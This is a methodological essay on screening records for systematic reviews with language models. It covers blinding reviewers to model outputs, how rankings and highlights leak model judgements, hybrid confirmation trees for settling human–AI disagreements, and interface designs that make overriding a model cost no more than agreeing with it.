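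Doctors behaved differently in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026). Five specialists made their own diagnosis before consulting an AI agent, while six other doctors worked with it from the start. The specialists' final diagnoses converged strongly with the agent's after they saw its evidence. The agent gave arguments as well as conclusions, which may be more persuasive than a flag on an X-ray. The groups were too small to draw strong conclusions about doctors in general.

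People who decide first can therefore stick to their answers or give them up easily. In Yan's experiment, trainee teachers who had decided first changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 10.3% of cases with misleading advice, and a wrong answer to a correct one in 19.5% of cases with good advice. Since both kinds of change are common, a review team needs a rule for changes made after reviewers see the model's answer.

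The simplest rule is that the reviewer's first decision remains their vote, even if they later change their mind. If that decision differs from the model's, the record goes to full-text review or to an adjudicator. This prevents a stubborn reviewer from blocking a study that the model found, or a persuadable one from dropping a study because the model excluded it. The team should also use these first decisions to measure agreement or the model's sensitivity.

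If a team allows changes, a change from "exclude" to "include" can take effect immediately, but the reverse should need a second person's approval, because a wrong exclusion is the more serious mistake. The software should keep both decisions, their times and the reason for the change.

In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used a related rule when labelling short texts for Duolingo, a language-learning company. Annotators made their own judgements before anyone considered a model's output. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. This protects human decisions from casual revision, but in screening it would also preserve a wrong exclusion when the evidence is unclear, so a screening team should include disputed records by default.

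### What screening software shows

*TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension for screening records with or without AI. Its "Blind" switch hides other reviewers' decisions but not the language model's. If the model has already run, the reviewer sees its estimated probability of inclusion next to each abstract, with the passages it used as evidence highlighted. A team could turn on "Blind" and truthfully report that its two reviewers were blinded to each other, even though both had seen the same answers from the model.

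At the full-text stage, the extension hides the model's decision and probability unless the team turns "Blind" off. It still highlights the model's evidence, but in a single colour that does not show whether a passage supports inclusion. The team can also hide the highlights. The default blinding is therefore stronger at full text than at the abstract stage, where wrong exclusions are harder to notice.

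Teams can work around this by finishing the human screening of abstracts before they run the model. The extension records the time of each decision, so teams can show that the human decisions came first. Blinding between reviewers is weaker, because anyone on the team can open the extension's shared spreadsheet and look up other people's decisions. Kataoka and colleagues ask reviewers not to do this, and point out that finding a particular decision takes more effort than screening the record.

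The tool described in *AISysRev* also lets people screen without any model input. Once models have run, its manual screening page shows each model's yes-or-no decision, ordinal rating and probability. In a trial with 137 papers, two experts classed 24 as borderline, and the models often got these wrong. One abstract about hackathons (programming competitions) mentioned time pressure only in its findings. The experts would have kept it for a review of time pressure in software engineering, but the models often excluded it. A reviewer may therefore see several models reject a borderline paper, the kind on which they are least reliable.

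On other platforms, "blind" may have the same narrow meaning. Among the AI-assisted reviews that Abogunrin and colleagues collected, the most common screening tools were ASReview (24 reviews), Rayyan's machine-learning feature (18), Nested Knowledge (8) and EPPI-Reviewer (5). A team using any platform, including Covidence or DistillerSR, should check what the current version shows reviewers before screening starts. Someone can import ten records into a test project, run the AI features, log in as an ordinary reviewer and note everything that appears before they make a decision. This takes less than an hour, and the team can save screenshots with the version number as evidence of what its reviewers could see.

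### Closing the leaks

Software that hides the model's prediction can still reveal it indirectly, probably most often through the order of the records, since Abogunrin and colleagues found that relevance ranking was the main AI feature used in screening. Suppose a ranking puts 38 of 40 relevant records among the first 400 of 2,000. Nearly one in ten of the first 400 is relevant, compared with one in 800 of the rest. A reviewer who meets the tai chi abstract at position 1,700 has good reason to expect it to be irrelevant, and may exclude it without considering who attends community clinics.

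Ranking also affects when screening stops. *AISysRev* suggests that rapid review teams might stop after excluding ten papers in a row. Even if 10% of the remaining papers were relevant, a perfect screener would exclude the next ten about 35% of the time. A reviewer who has come to expect irrelevant papers may also produce such a run by wrongly excluding relevant ones.

Shuffling the records removes this leak, but the team can no longer stop early. If it would otherwise have stopped after 800 of 2,000 records, screening the other 1,200 would take 12 more hours at 100 an hour. A team with two human reviewers could give one the ranked list and the other a shuffled one, so that the second judges without this hint. The ranking should then be trained only on the first reviewer's decisions, because otherwise the second reviewer's choices could affect the order the first one sees.

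Highlighted passages direct attention even when their colour is neutral. If the only highlighted phrase in a paper is "mean age 41", a reviewer looking for trials in older people can guess what the model decided. In the tai chi abstract, a highlight on "adults" would make that word seem decisive and draw attention away from "community clinics". A team can instead choose keywords before screening and highlight them in every record, which the TiAb extension allows. Reviewers will then spend longer finding the relevant passages, particularly in full papers.

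Summaries can leak a model's judgement through what they leave out. A team can hide them until the reviewer has read the original abstract and made a decision, but this loses most of the time they save. For the neurology trainees, that saving was about five to six hours per thousand articles. A compromise that loses less time is to give summaries to only one of two human reviewers. The team should also avoid using the same model to write the summaries and cast a vote, since one misreading could then affect both the human's decision and the model's.

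Showing reviewers a confidence score is close to showing them the model's verdict, but if the score is hidden, they can't use it to decide where to concentrate. The software can still use scores to send uncertain records to a second human, provided it also sends some randomly chosen records that the model was sure about. Otherwise the second reviewer will know that the model was unsure about every record they receive.

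A sample containing only the model's exclusions, like the 66 records re-screened in the schizophrenia review, has the same problem. If 200 records the model rejected are mixed with 200 it kept, in random order and without labels, the reviewer can infer less about the model's decision from a record's presence in the sample. This also doubles the reading, adding two hours at 100 records an hour. The reviewer should not know the proportions, because a reviewer who knew that half the records were rejects could still adjust their decisions to match.

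A person screening a queue made up of disagreements can also infer that the models disagreed on most of its records, and may treat them as borderline before reading them. Eicher and da Silva, who used such a queue, automatically retained 802 records on which their two models agreed and sent 303 to people, who kept 80 and dropped 223. Adding some records on which the models agreed would hide the disagreement, but people would then have to read records that the team had hoped to leave to the models.

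The person who sets up the model may learn a lot about its answers without seeing any individual decision. In the TiAb extension, users choose the probability above which the model counts a record as included, while a preview shows how many records each setting would keep. Someone who knows that the model keeps 60 of 2,000 records may become reluctant to keep 200. If the team has enough people, a colleague who does not screen can set up the model.

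Human decisions can also leak to the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) concerns this problem in medical diagnosis. One of its prompts tells the AI to ask whether the clinician wants to share an assessment before the AI begins its "independent analysis". A clinician who does so may steer the AI towards a right or wrong diagnosis, so the AI's agreement is then weaker evidence that the clinician was correct.

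In screening, this can happen when a team includes its own decisions in the prompt as examples or lets the software keep learning from them. Blinding the human does not prevent it. The team can instead use a separate set of records to instruct the model, then leave the model unchanged for the rest of the review. A second human has to screen those records to provide an independent check, which takes about another hour for 100 records. The team also gives up any improvement the model would have gained from later decisions.

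## Separate judgements compared with AI advice

A team that hides the model's answer from its human assessors has more disagreements to settle than one that shows it. That extra work is hard to justify unless it leads to better decisions than showing the answer as advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in ten datasets. Separate judgements were more accurate in all ten, though not always by a clear margin.

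The arrangement, called a *hybrid confirmation tree*, builds on *Confirmation trees* (2023). A human and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second human judges the case, also without AI advice, and that answer is final. If a reviewer kept the tai chi abstract and the model excluded it, a colleague would decide.

### How the comparison worked

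Berger and colleagues recombined 41,809 judgements that 1,229 people had made in earlier experiments, so nobody used the tree to make decisions in this study. Doctors had looked for skin cancer or classified growths found during colonoscopies. Other participants had judged whether videos, headlines or hotel reviews were genuine, whether beer and book reviews were positive, and whether offenders would be rearrested.

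For each case, the researchers worked out what the tree would have decided from the AI's answer and those of every possible pair of people who had judged the case without advice. They averaged the results and compared the average with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice.

Across the pooled datasets, the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain ranged from 0.2 points for beer reviews to 6.6 for hotel reviews, and in four datasets the interval included zero. The unweighted average of the ten gains is 3.4 points. The pooled figure is higher because more than half of the cases are rearrest predictions made by lay people, where the gain was 5.8 points. In the four medical datasets, which are closer to the work of trained reviewers, the gains were between 1.1 and 4.7 points.

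The tree also needs more people. In the paper's main results, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker, though its cost table gives a lower figure, 20%, for expert endoscopists.

### When the AI was wrong

The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people given the AI's advice on cases the AI got right, and 11.89 points less accurate on cases the AI got wrong. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

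The difference comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements between the person and the AI. The AI was right and the person's own answer was wrong in about 21 of every 100 cases, and the reverse was true in about 13.

| Conflicts settled correctly, per 100 cases | AI right, person wrong (21) | AI wrong, person right (13) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person sees the AI's advice | 7.1 (34%) | 10.4 (80%) | 17.5 |
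| Second human breaks the tie | 14.9 (71%) | 6.1 (47%) | 21.0 |

Advised people who were already right only had to keep their answer when the AI was wrong, and they did so 80% of the time. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's error only 47% of the time, because they had to solve the case from scratch and people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does. But advised people also tended to keep their wrong answers, adopting correct advice in only 34% of conflicts. They got about 14 cases per 100 wrong by ignoring good advice and fewer than three by accepting bad advice.

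The deference rate averaged 34% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. Counting accepted correct advice as hits and accepted wrong advice as false alarms, these averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People could barely tell good advice from bad, and they were reluctant to take either. *Hybrid Confirmation Trees*, a page on Berger's website about earlier work on skin cancer, had instead identified people copying the AI's mistakes as the problem. That happened here too, but it did much less harm than ignoring good advice.

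Some of the reluctance may come from how the original experiments were designed. The rearrest and deepfake experiments and one of the skin cancer experiments used a commit-first workflow, so people may have anchored on their first answers, as the veterinary radiologists seem to have done. Reviewers who see "exclude" before they read the abstract might defer more to the model. The comparison is therefore partly evidence about how to resolve disagreements between a commit-first reviewer and a model, and it favours asking a third party over asking the reviewer to reconsider.

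The 34% and 20% may also be too low. In four datasets, different people judged with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often advice changed a judgement. Where everyone without advice already agreed with the AI, the team set the rate to zero, although nobody in those cases had opposing advice to accept.

### Explanations and expert tie-breakers

Four of the datasets also included advice with explanations, in 16 variations. The tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. These counts overstate the evidence for the tree, partly because three of the 11 showed people an explanation without the AI's verdict, so they had no recommendation to follow. Of the 13 variations that showed a verdict, the tree was clearly better in one, on skin cancer, and clearly worse in two. In the other ten, the interval for the difference in accuracy includes zero.

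Separate judgements did clearly worse than AI advice in two comparisons, both from the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tie-breaker who does little better than chance will often reject the AI's correct answers. People paired with a low-performing tie-breaker did slightly worse than with advice, while those paired with a high performer did 5.6 to 17 points better, depending on their own skill. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff for tie-breaking. In a systematic review, that would mean giving disputed records to the most experienced screener.

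The study appears to have no published reply or independent replication. The nearest supporting evidence comes from an overlapping team. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a summary from the Berlin research centre Science of Intelligence, reports that adding an AI to a group of human diagnosticians improved the group's diagnoses.

### The accuracy formula

Let pH be the chance that a human is right and pA the chance that the AI is right, and suppose that all errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

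- The first human and the AI are both right: pH·pA
- The first human is right, the AI is wrong, and the second human is right: pH²(1 − pA)
- The first human is wrong, the AI is right, and the second human is right: (1 − pH)·pA·pH

Its accuracy is the sum:

- Accuracy = pH·pA + pH²(1 − pA) + (1 − pH)·pA·pH

With pH = 0.8 and pA = 0.9, the tree is right with probability 0.720 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 0.928, compared with 0.8 for one human, 0.9 for the AI and 0.896 for a majority vote of three humans. The first human and the AI disagree in 26% of cases, so the tree uses an average of 1.26 people per case.

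The formula for AI advice has the same structure, but the advised person settles the conflict. The second human's chance of being right is replaced by the advised person's chance of rejecting wrong advice in the second term, and of accepting right advice in the third. Advice can therefore match the tree if people judge the AI's advice as well as the second human judges the case. In the ten datasets, people rejected wrong advice 80% of the time and accepted right advice 34% of the time. At those rates, advised people in this example would be right only 84.5% of the time.

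Assuming that errors are independent overstates the tree's accuracy. If they were independent, tie-breakers would be right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, but in the data they were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong. *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a companion paper by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), adds shared errors to the formula by treating some of the AI's and the second human's answers as copies of the first human's. If 30% of the second human's answers and 20% of the AI's are copies, and everyone's overall accuracy stays the same, the tree's accuracy falls from 92.8% to 87.6%, below that of the AI alone.

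This happened in the companion paper's six datasets. The tree beat a majority vote of three humans by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six. Other ways of combining people with AI often have the same problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments with generative AI and found that people working with it did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone.

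### Applying the tree to screening

None of the ten datasets comes from a systematic review, and in several of them about half the cases were positive, whereas relevant records are much rarer in systematic reviews. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, reran the searches for 23 Cochrane reviews and got 119,695 records with abstracts, of which the reviews had included 271, or about one in 440. At that rate, a gain of 4.45 points in accuracy could come entirely from rejecting irrelevant records. Encouragingly, the tree caught more of the positive cases than advised people did in all ten datasets, though it did better on negative cases in only five.

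The formula also works for sensitivity if pH and pA stand for the chance of keeping a relevant study. With the sensitivities used earlier, 0.87 for the human and 0.90 for the model, tie-breaking keeps 96.0% of relevant studies. Sending a record to full-text review if either assessor includes it keeps 98.7%. The two assessors disagree on 20.4 of every 100 relevant studies, and the second human, who breaks the ties and also misses 13%, drops 2.7 of them. Even a model that never missed a relevant study would raise sensitivity under tie-breaking only to 98.3%, because a study would still be dropped if both humans excluded it.

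The earlier comparison of workflows assumed that someone settled every disagreement correctly. If a colleague with the usual miss rate settles them from the same abstracts, parallel screening loses 4.0 of every 100 relevant studies rather than 1.3. Showing the model's answers would still be worse, because the team would lose 5.8 with 30% deference and the same tie-breaker.

Advancing every disputed record avoids those losses but means more reading. Suppose a search returns 2,000 records, 40 of them relevant, and the human wrongly includes 4% of the irrelevant ones while the model wrongly includes 10%. These rates are close to those Sanghera and colleagues measured for three human researchers and GPT-4o, an older model. The table is based on the assumptions that errors are independent, breaking a tie takes 90 seconds, and reading an irrelevant paper in full takes ten minutes.

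| Rule for disagreements | Relevant studies kept, of 40 | Irrelevant papers read in full | Ties to break | Hours on ties and irrelevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human settles all of them | 38.4 | 18 | 267 | 10 |
| Human's inclusions advance; second human settles the model's extra inclusions | 38.9 | 86 | 193 | 19 |
| Either inclusion advances | 39.5 | 267 | 0 | 44 |

In this example, the most inclusive rule takes about 35 hours more than tie-breaking and keeps about one more relevant study. A team preparing a clinical guideline might accept the extra work, while a team doing a rapid review might prefer the compromise in the middle row. The inclusive rule would take less time with a more selective model. A team can also adjust the tree by making the model include more studies. If the model includes everything, the tree becomes a rule under which one human's vote to include a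 study is enough, as Berger and colleagues point out in the companion paper.

Tie-breaking could lose more relevant studies than the formula predicts if abstracts that mislead the model also mislead the second human. If we replace the 87% with the 71% and 47% from the ten datasets, the tree would keep only 90.7% of relevant studies. Those rates come from other tasks, but a recent review gives a similar result.

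### Tie-breaking in a real review

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared nine sets of decisions, two from humans and seven from language models, on the same 1,131 records about the social meaning of gaze. The review's lead author screened every record, and four trained students divided the same records among themselves. The lead author and the students could not see each other's decisions, and the models screened the records after the humans had finished. Full-text reading later confirmed 316 eligible records. The lead author had kept 262 of these, the students 260, and GPT-5.4 261 in its first run on files of about 100 records.

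Figalová and colleagues did not test tie-breaking, but their counts allow an estimate. The lead author and GPT-5.4 both kept 216 of the eligible records and disagreed about 91. If the students had broken the ties, they would have kept between 65 and 77 of those 91, bringing the total to between 281 and 293, or 89% to 93% of eligible records. The estimate is a range because the published overlaps are for pairs of screeners, not all three together. Advancing every record that either the lead author or GPT-5.4 included would have kept 307, or 97%.

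The extra reading was less of a burden here than in the invented example. The inclusive rule would have sent 648 records to full-text review, and tie-breaking would have sent between 431 and 619. Relevant records were unusually common, partly because the lead author had already removed 4,160 records by title, so the balance would be different in a typical search. The percentages are somewhat too high for both rules, since nobody checked the full text of records excluded by every workflow used to select papers.

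It also mattered who was paired with the model. GPT-5.4 missed nine eligible records that the lead author also missed, about as many as independent errors would produce, and 20 that the students also missed. Adding a second run of the same model helped less than adding a person. Two runs of GPT-5.4 with the same instructions disagreed on 94 records, but they kept only 276 of the eligible ones even when inclusion by one run was enough to keep a record.

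Tie-breakers in a live review would also have a harder task than those in the recombined data, who judged ordinary mixtures of cases without knowing that anyone disagreed. In Mäntylä and colleagues' software engineering reviews, many disagreements were about what a criterion meant. One model excluded a paper about Volvo Trucks because it classed the company as outside the software industry, while the researcher included any company that develops software. A tie-breaker who had not discussed that definition with the team would have to guess which meaning the team intended.

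Another opinion on the same abstract also adds little when the abstract leaves out information the assessor needs, as the tai chi trial's does. Tie-breaking fits better at the full-text stage, where the assessors have the whole paper and the team has to reach a final decision.

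## When disagreeing costs more than agreeing, and how to make the costs equal

A tie-breaker can settle a disagreement only if the reviewer records it. Suppose the model has marked the abstract of a tai chi trial "exclude," but the reviewer thinks the trial is probably relevant. One keystroke would confirm the exclusion. To keep the trial, the reviewer has to clear the pre-filled answer, choose another from a menu, type a reason and perhaps defend the decision at the next team meeting. With 300 records still to screen, the reviewer may let the exclusion stand.

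This reviewer still believes that the trial is probably relevant, so they have not anchored on the model's answer or trusted it too much. But acting on that belief takes more effort than ignoring it. Harris and French said that checkers missed some medical coding errors for the same reason: changing a code took more work than leaving it alone.

### Where the extra costs come from

Some of the extra work of disagreeing with the model comes from the software. A reviewer who disagrees may have to undo a pre-filled answer, click through a confirmation box or type a reason, while a reviewer who agrees does none of this. In data extraction, a reviewer who rejects a number usually has to find the right one.

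Overriding the model can also lead to extra work and awkwardness with colleagues later. If every disagreement goes to a meeting, a reviewer who overrides the model 200 times will face a long meeting. If a senior colleague chose the model and wrote its instructions, overriding it can feel like criticising that colleague. A junior reviewer may also expect to have to explain each override, but nobody asks them to explain why they agreed.

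### How a small cost changes a decision

Let B be what a correct decision is worth to the reviewer, measured in the seconds of effort they would give up for it, and let c be the extra effort of overriding the model. If the reviewer believes that the model is wrong with probability q, then:

- Value of accepting = (1 − q)B
- Value of overriding = qB − c

Overriding is worthwhile only if q is greater than 1/2 + c/(2B).

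Suppose B is 60 seconds. If overriding takes no extra time, the reviewer overrides whenever the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If it takes 20 extra seconds, the reviewer overrides only when the model has more than a 67% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who thinks the tai chi trial has a 60% chance of being relevant would keep it in the first case and exclude it in the second. Once the extra time reaches 60 seconds, the threshold is 100% and the reviewer never overrides.

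An extra 20 seconds of effort also discourages overriding an "include". When the model recommends "include", the reviewer would exclude the record only if its chance of relevance was below 33%. Between 33% and 67%, the reviewer records whatever the model recommended.

Effort alone can therefore produce a substantial deference rate. Suppose that seeing the model's answer does not change the reviewer's beliefs, and that q is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across the records where they disagree with it. If disagreeing takes 20 seconds longer than agreeing, the reviewer gives up the third of those disagreements they are least sure about. This makes d 33%, slightly more than the 30% that tripled the number of lost studies in the earlier example.

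A decision may be worth far less to the reviewer than to the review. Let W be the loss from keeping an irrelevant record and L the loss from excluding a relevant one. When the model recommends "exclude", the reviewer keeps the record if its chance of relevance is above (W + c)/(W + L). If W and L both equal B, this is the same threshold as before.

Suppose the team counts W as ten minutes of reading and L as 190 minutes. It would want to keep any record with more than a 5% chance of relevance, and 20 seconds of extra clicks would raise that threshold only to 5.2%. The clicks would barely affect a reviewer who cared as much as the team, but they matter much more to a tired reviewer who treats each record as worth a minute.

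### Being wrong against the model's advice

Some costs arise only if the override turns out to be a mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In one of their examples, an algorithm recommends jailing a defendant, and the judge fears the repercussions of releasing someone who then commits a crime. So the judge may follow the recommendation despite having private information that the defendant is low-risk.

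McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why people might feel this extra loss. One is institutional, since departing from a recommendation can trigger an audit or a backlash. The other is psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains and can come to treat the recommendation as their reference point.

In screening, excluding a record is the risky action and including it is the safe one. Let D₁ be the extra loss the reviewer feels after keeping an irrelevant record that the model wanted to exclude, and D₂ the extra loss after excluding a relevant record that the model wanted to keep. The reviewer then includes a record if its chance of relevance is above:

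- W/(W + L) with no recommendation
- (W + D₁)/(W + L + D₁) if the model recommends "exclude"
- W/(W + L + D₂) if the model recommends "include"

With W = 1 and L = 4, the reviewer working alone keeps any record with more than a 20% chance of relevance. If D₁ is 1, an "exclude" recommendation raises that threshold to 33%. If D₂ is 4, an "include" recommendation lowers it to 11%. As McLaughlin and Spiess point out, the decisions then reveal less of what the reviewer knows about the record, because the reviewer follows the recommendation in cases where their own information favors the opposite decision.

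Screening probably makes D₁ more important than it looks. If a reviewer keeps a record against the model's advice and is wrong, someone finds out at the full-text stage, but usually nobody finds out if the reviewer accepts a wrong exclusion. A reviewer who wants to avoid embarrassment therefore has a reason to accept the model's exclusions, even though the team needs reviewers to question them.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving recommendations less often when people find them hard to depart from. They also suggest having the algorithm sometimes output "don't know", or withhold its risk score, when its prediction is uncertain. A screening tool could show no recommendation for its least certain records, leaving the reviewer nothing to override. The reviewer would still know that the prediction was uncertain, but this would not push them towards including or excluding the record. Withholding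 uncertain recommendations would not help when the model confidently recommended excluding a relevant study.

The model shows what follows if people feel such losses, but not how large the losses are. Measuring the effect of an extra cost requires an experiment that changes that cost for some people and not others.

### When correcting an error means typing a value

Beck and colleagues ran such an experiment with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and inserted errors like those language models had made in earlier work. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The workers marked each value as correct or incorrect.

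The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. After marking a value as incorrect, one group had to type the correct value, while the other could move on. Everyone saw ten tables, and the analysis covered the last seven, in which the AI was wrong four times and right three times.

As mentioned earlier, people who had to type a value made fewer corrections. They accepted more of the AI's errors, as the threshold model predicts, but they also rejected fewer of its correct values. Before adjustment, they were slightly more accurate than the others, at 68% against 66%. After adjusting for factors such as age, attitudes to AI and time spent, Beck and colleagues found no difference in accuracy.

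The preprint's abstract says that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The abstract of the version Beck and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026 also reports fewer corrections and more accepted errors. Neither abstract mentions the fall in needless corrections or the effect on accuracy, so someone who read only the abstracts could easily conclude that the typing requirement had made people less accurate.

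Accuracy rose by two points even though people accepted more errors, so the number of needless corrections must have fallen by more than the number of accepted errors rose. If, for example, the share of errors accepted rose by three percentage points, the share of correct values rejected must have fallen by almost nine.

One table may account for much of that fall. The AI's value for BlackBerry was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants got it right. Anything that discouraged people from rejecting the AI's answer would have helped them on that table. The analysis included only three correct values, so a different choice of tables might have changed the accuracy result.

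Having to type a value may also lead participants to recheck the table, whereas an extra confirmation box would only add effort. A participant who suspects an error and looks for the right number may find that the AI already had it. In an earlier version of the study, part of the dissertation *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), participants spent more time when they had to supply corrections. Some of that time was typing, but some may have gone into checking.

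A screening team cares more about the accepted errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 records, the screener excluded 933, two of them wrongly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer checking these exclusions overrides 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones when an override takes one click, but 60% and 3% when it requires a typed reason. Requiring a reason saves the team from reading about 19 irrelevant papers, or about three hours of work at ten minutes each. It also reduces the average number of relevant studies rescued from 1.6 to 1.2. Accuracy on these records rises by two percentage points, as in the simple comparison, although the review is more likely to miss a relevant study.

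Beck and colleagues also tried to make accuracy worth more by offering some participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%. In the threshold model, this raises B and should lead to more overrides. The bonus had no meaningful effect, but it was a weak test because a participant with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence for ten tables, or less than a penny per table.

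Showing people three wrong values at the start instead of three correct ones did not make them noticeably more suspicious of later values. Their attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, mattered more than any of the experimental changes. People sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, but made more needless corrections. Who is on a team may therefore matter more than how easy overrides are, though a team can make overrides easier in an afternoon.

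The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's values, so it cannot show how much people deferred when corrections took no extra effort. It was also short, and Beck and colleagues note that typing corrections might feel more burdensome as a task goes on. Reviewers who have to give a reason for each override may likewise come to mind it more as the overrides add up.

### Suggestions and pre-filled labels

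Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, did include people who worked without suggestions. They recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations, mainly discussions in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. The main experiment used 200 excerpts and 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt under each condition.

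One group received no help. A second saw GPT-4's labels listed after the excerpt as "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list described as "Suggested tags from AI". A fourth saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted in the answer form, which Schroeder and colleagues also describe as pre-filling.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people applied | 40% | 81–87% |
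| GPT-4's labels that at least four applied | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five applied | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting suggestions. Pre-filled labels produced the highest rate of unanimous agreement, at 38%. The majority vote, treated as a single assessor, rejected 60% of GPT-4's labels when nobody had seen them and 13% to 19% when people had. This gives a deference rate of 68% to 78% for the labels that GPT-4 suggested. Individual people's rates could be quite different, because a majority vote can change when only one person changes their label.

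Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. At the majority threshold, all three forms of assistance were within six percentage points of each other. This result fits anchoring better than it fits a special trust in machines, although people who saw unlabelled suggestions may have guessed that they came from AI.

People who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text still had to select each label themselves, so they had to click to agree with it but not to ignore it. They still adopted most of its labels, perhaps because the suggestions spared them the harder work of comparing an excerpt with 20 possible labels. Counting clicks can miss this saved effort. A reviewer who sees "exclude" can likewise avoid thinking about an abstract, even if the include and exclude buttons are equally easy to press.

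The assisted groups were slower than the group without help, possibly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Comparing the assisted groups with each other is fairer, since they all did this extra task. Among them, pre-filled labels took about 12 seconds less per excerpt than text suggestions. A team that looked only at time might choose pre-filling, but it also produced the most copying.

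Showing people GPT-4's text suggestions greatly raised its measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from zero to one. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the majority labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen the suggestions. For one label, about trust in community organisations, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

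The suggestions could also have changed the study's findings. People identified "basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination in four excerpts without help and in 19 with text suggestions. There was no expert answer key, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been correct. But a researcher comparing people's motives would have reached a different conclusion depending on what the software showed the labellers.

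The workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they failed the built-in comprehension questions about as often as everyone else. Trained reviewers applying agreed criteria may well defer less than online workers doing a subjective task. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a newer model would probably make better suggestions, but people might copy those just as readily.

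### An exact definition of override parity

To define override parity exactly, let K(x, m) be the cost to the reviewer of recording decision x when the model recommends m. Parity requires both of these:

- K(include, include) = K(include, exclude)
- K(exclude, exclude) = K(exclude, include)

The cost of a decision includes everything the reviewer expects to follow from it, such as clicks, typing, meetings and explanations. Even when agreeing and disagreeing with the model cost the same, including a study can cost more or less than excluding it.

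The table below compares four designs in which a click takes one second and giving a reason takes another 20. The last two columns show the probability of relevance above which the reviewer includes a record, if a correct decision is worth 60 seconds.

| When the software asks for a reason | Parity? | Threshold if the model says "include" | Threshold if the model says "exclude" |
|---|---|---|---|
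| For every override | No | 33% | 67% |
| Never | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| For every exclusion | Yes | 33% | 33% |
| Only for excluding what the model would include | No | 33% | 50% |

When agreeing and disagreeing with the model take equal effort to record, the two inclusion thresholds are equal, and that effort no longer pulls the reviewer towards the model's answer. Requiring a reason for every exclusion lowers both thresholds, so reviewers read more full texts but miss fewer studies. Requiring a reason only for overrides damages independence the most, although it may look like good record-keeping.

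### Designing for equal cost

The first change is to leave every answer blank until the reviewer chooses one. With a pre-selected "exclude", moving to the next record counts as agreement, so a considered exclusion and an unread record look the same in the log. The software should also prevent a batch from being saved while any decision is missing.

The buttons for including and excluding a record should be the same size, stay in the same places and have equally convenient keyboard shortcuts. They should be labelled "include" and "exclude" rather than "accept" and "reject". With "accept" and "reject", the reviewer is judging the model's recommendation, so the meaning of each button changes with that recommendation. If the model says "exclude", the reviewer has to press "reject" to include the record, which is easy to get wrong at speed.

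Whether reviewers must give a reason should depend on the decision they make, not on whether the model agrees. At full text, Cochrane already asks for explicit reasons for notable exclusions, so a team loses little by requiring a reason for every exclusion, including those the model agrees with. At title and abstract, where reporting the number of exclusions is enough, the team can drop typed reasons. If it wants some record of why studies were excluded, reviewers can press a single key for "wrong population" or "wrong study type".

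A less obvious imbalance arises if the software copies the model's written explanation into the reason field when reviewers agree but leaves the field empty when they disagree. Only reviewers who disagree then have to write anything. The field should start empty in both cases.

A button that accepts all the remaining recommendations makes agreeing almost effortless. If 1,800 proposed exclusions are waiting, one click can confirm them all, while keeping the tai chi trial means finding it in the list, opening it and changing its status. Without the button, each exclusion requires a separate action, which the software can time and log, although reviewers can still exclude papers without reading the abstracts.

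Adjudication can easily be the most time-consuming part of overriding the model. In the earlier comparison of workflows, each disagreement took someone 90 seconds to settle. If the first reviewer has to attend, overriding takes them 90 seconds longer. A reviewer who would spend at most 60 seconds to get a decision right would then never override the model, even when certain it was wrong.

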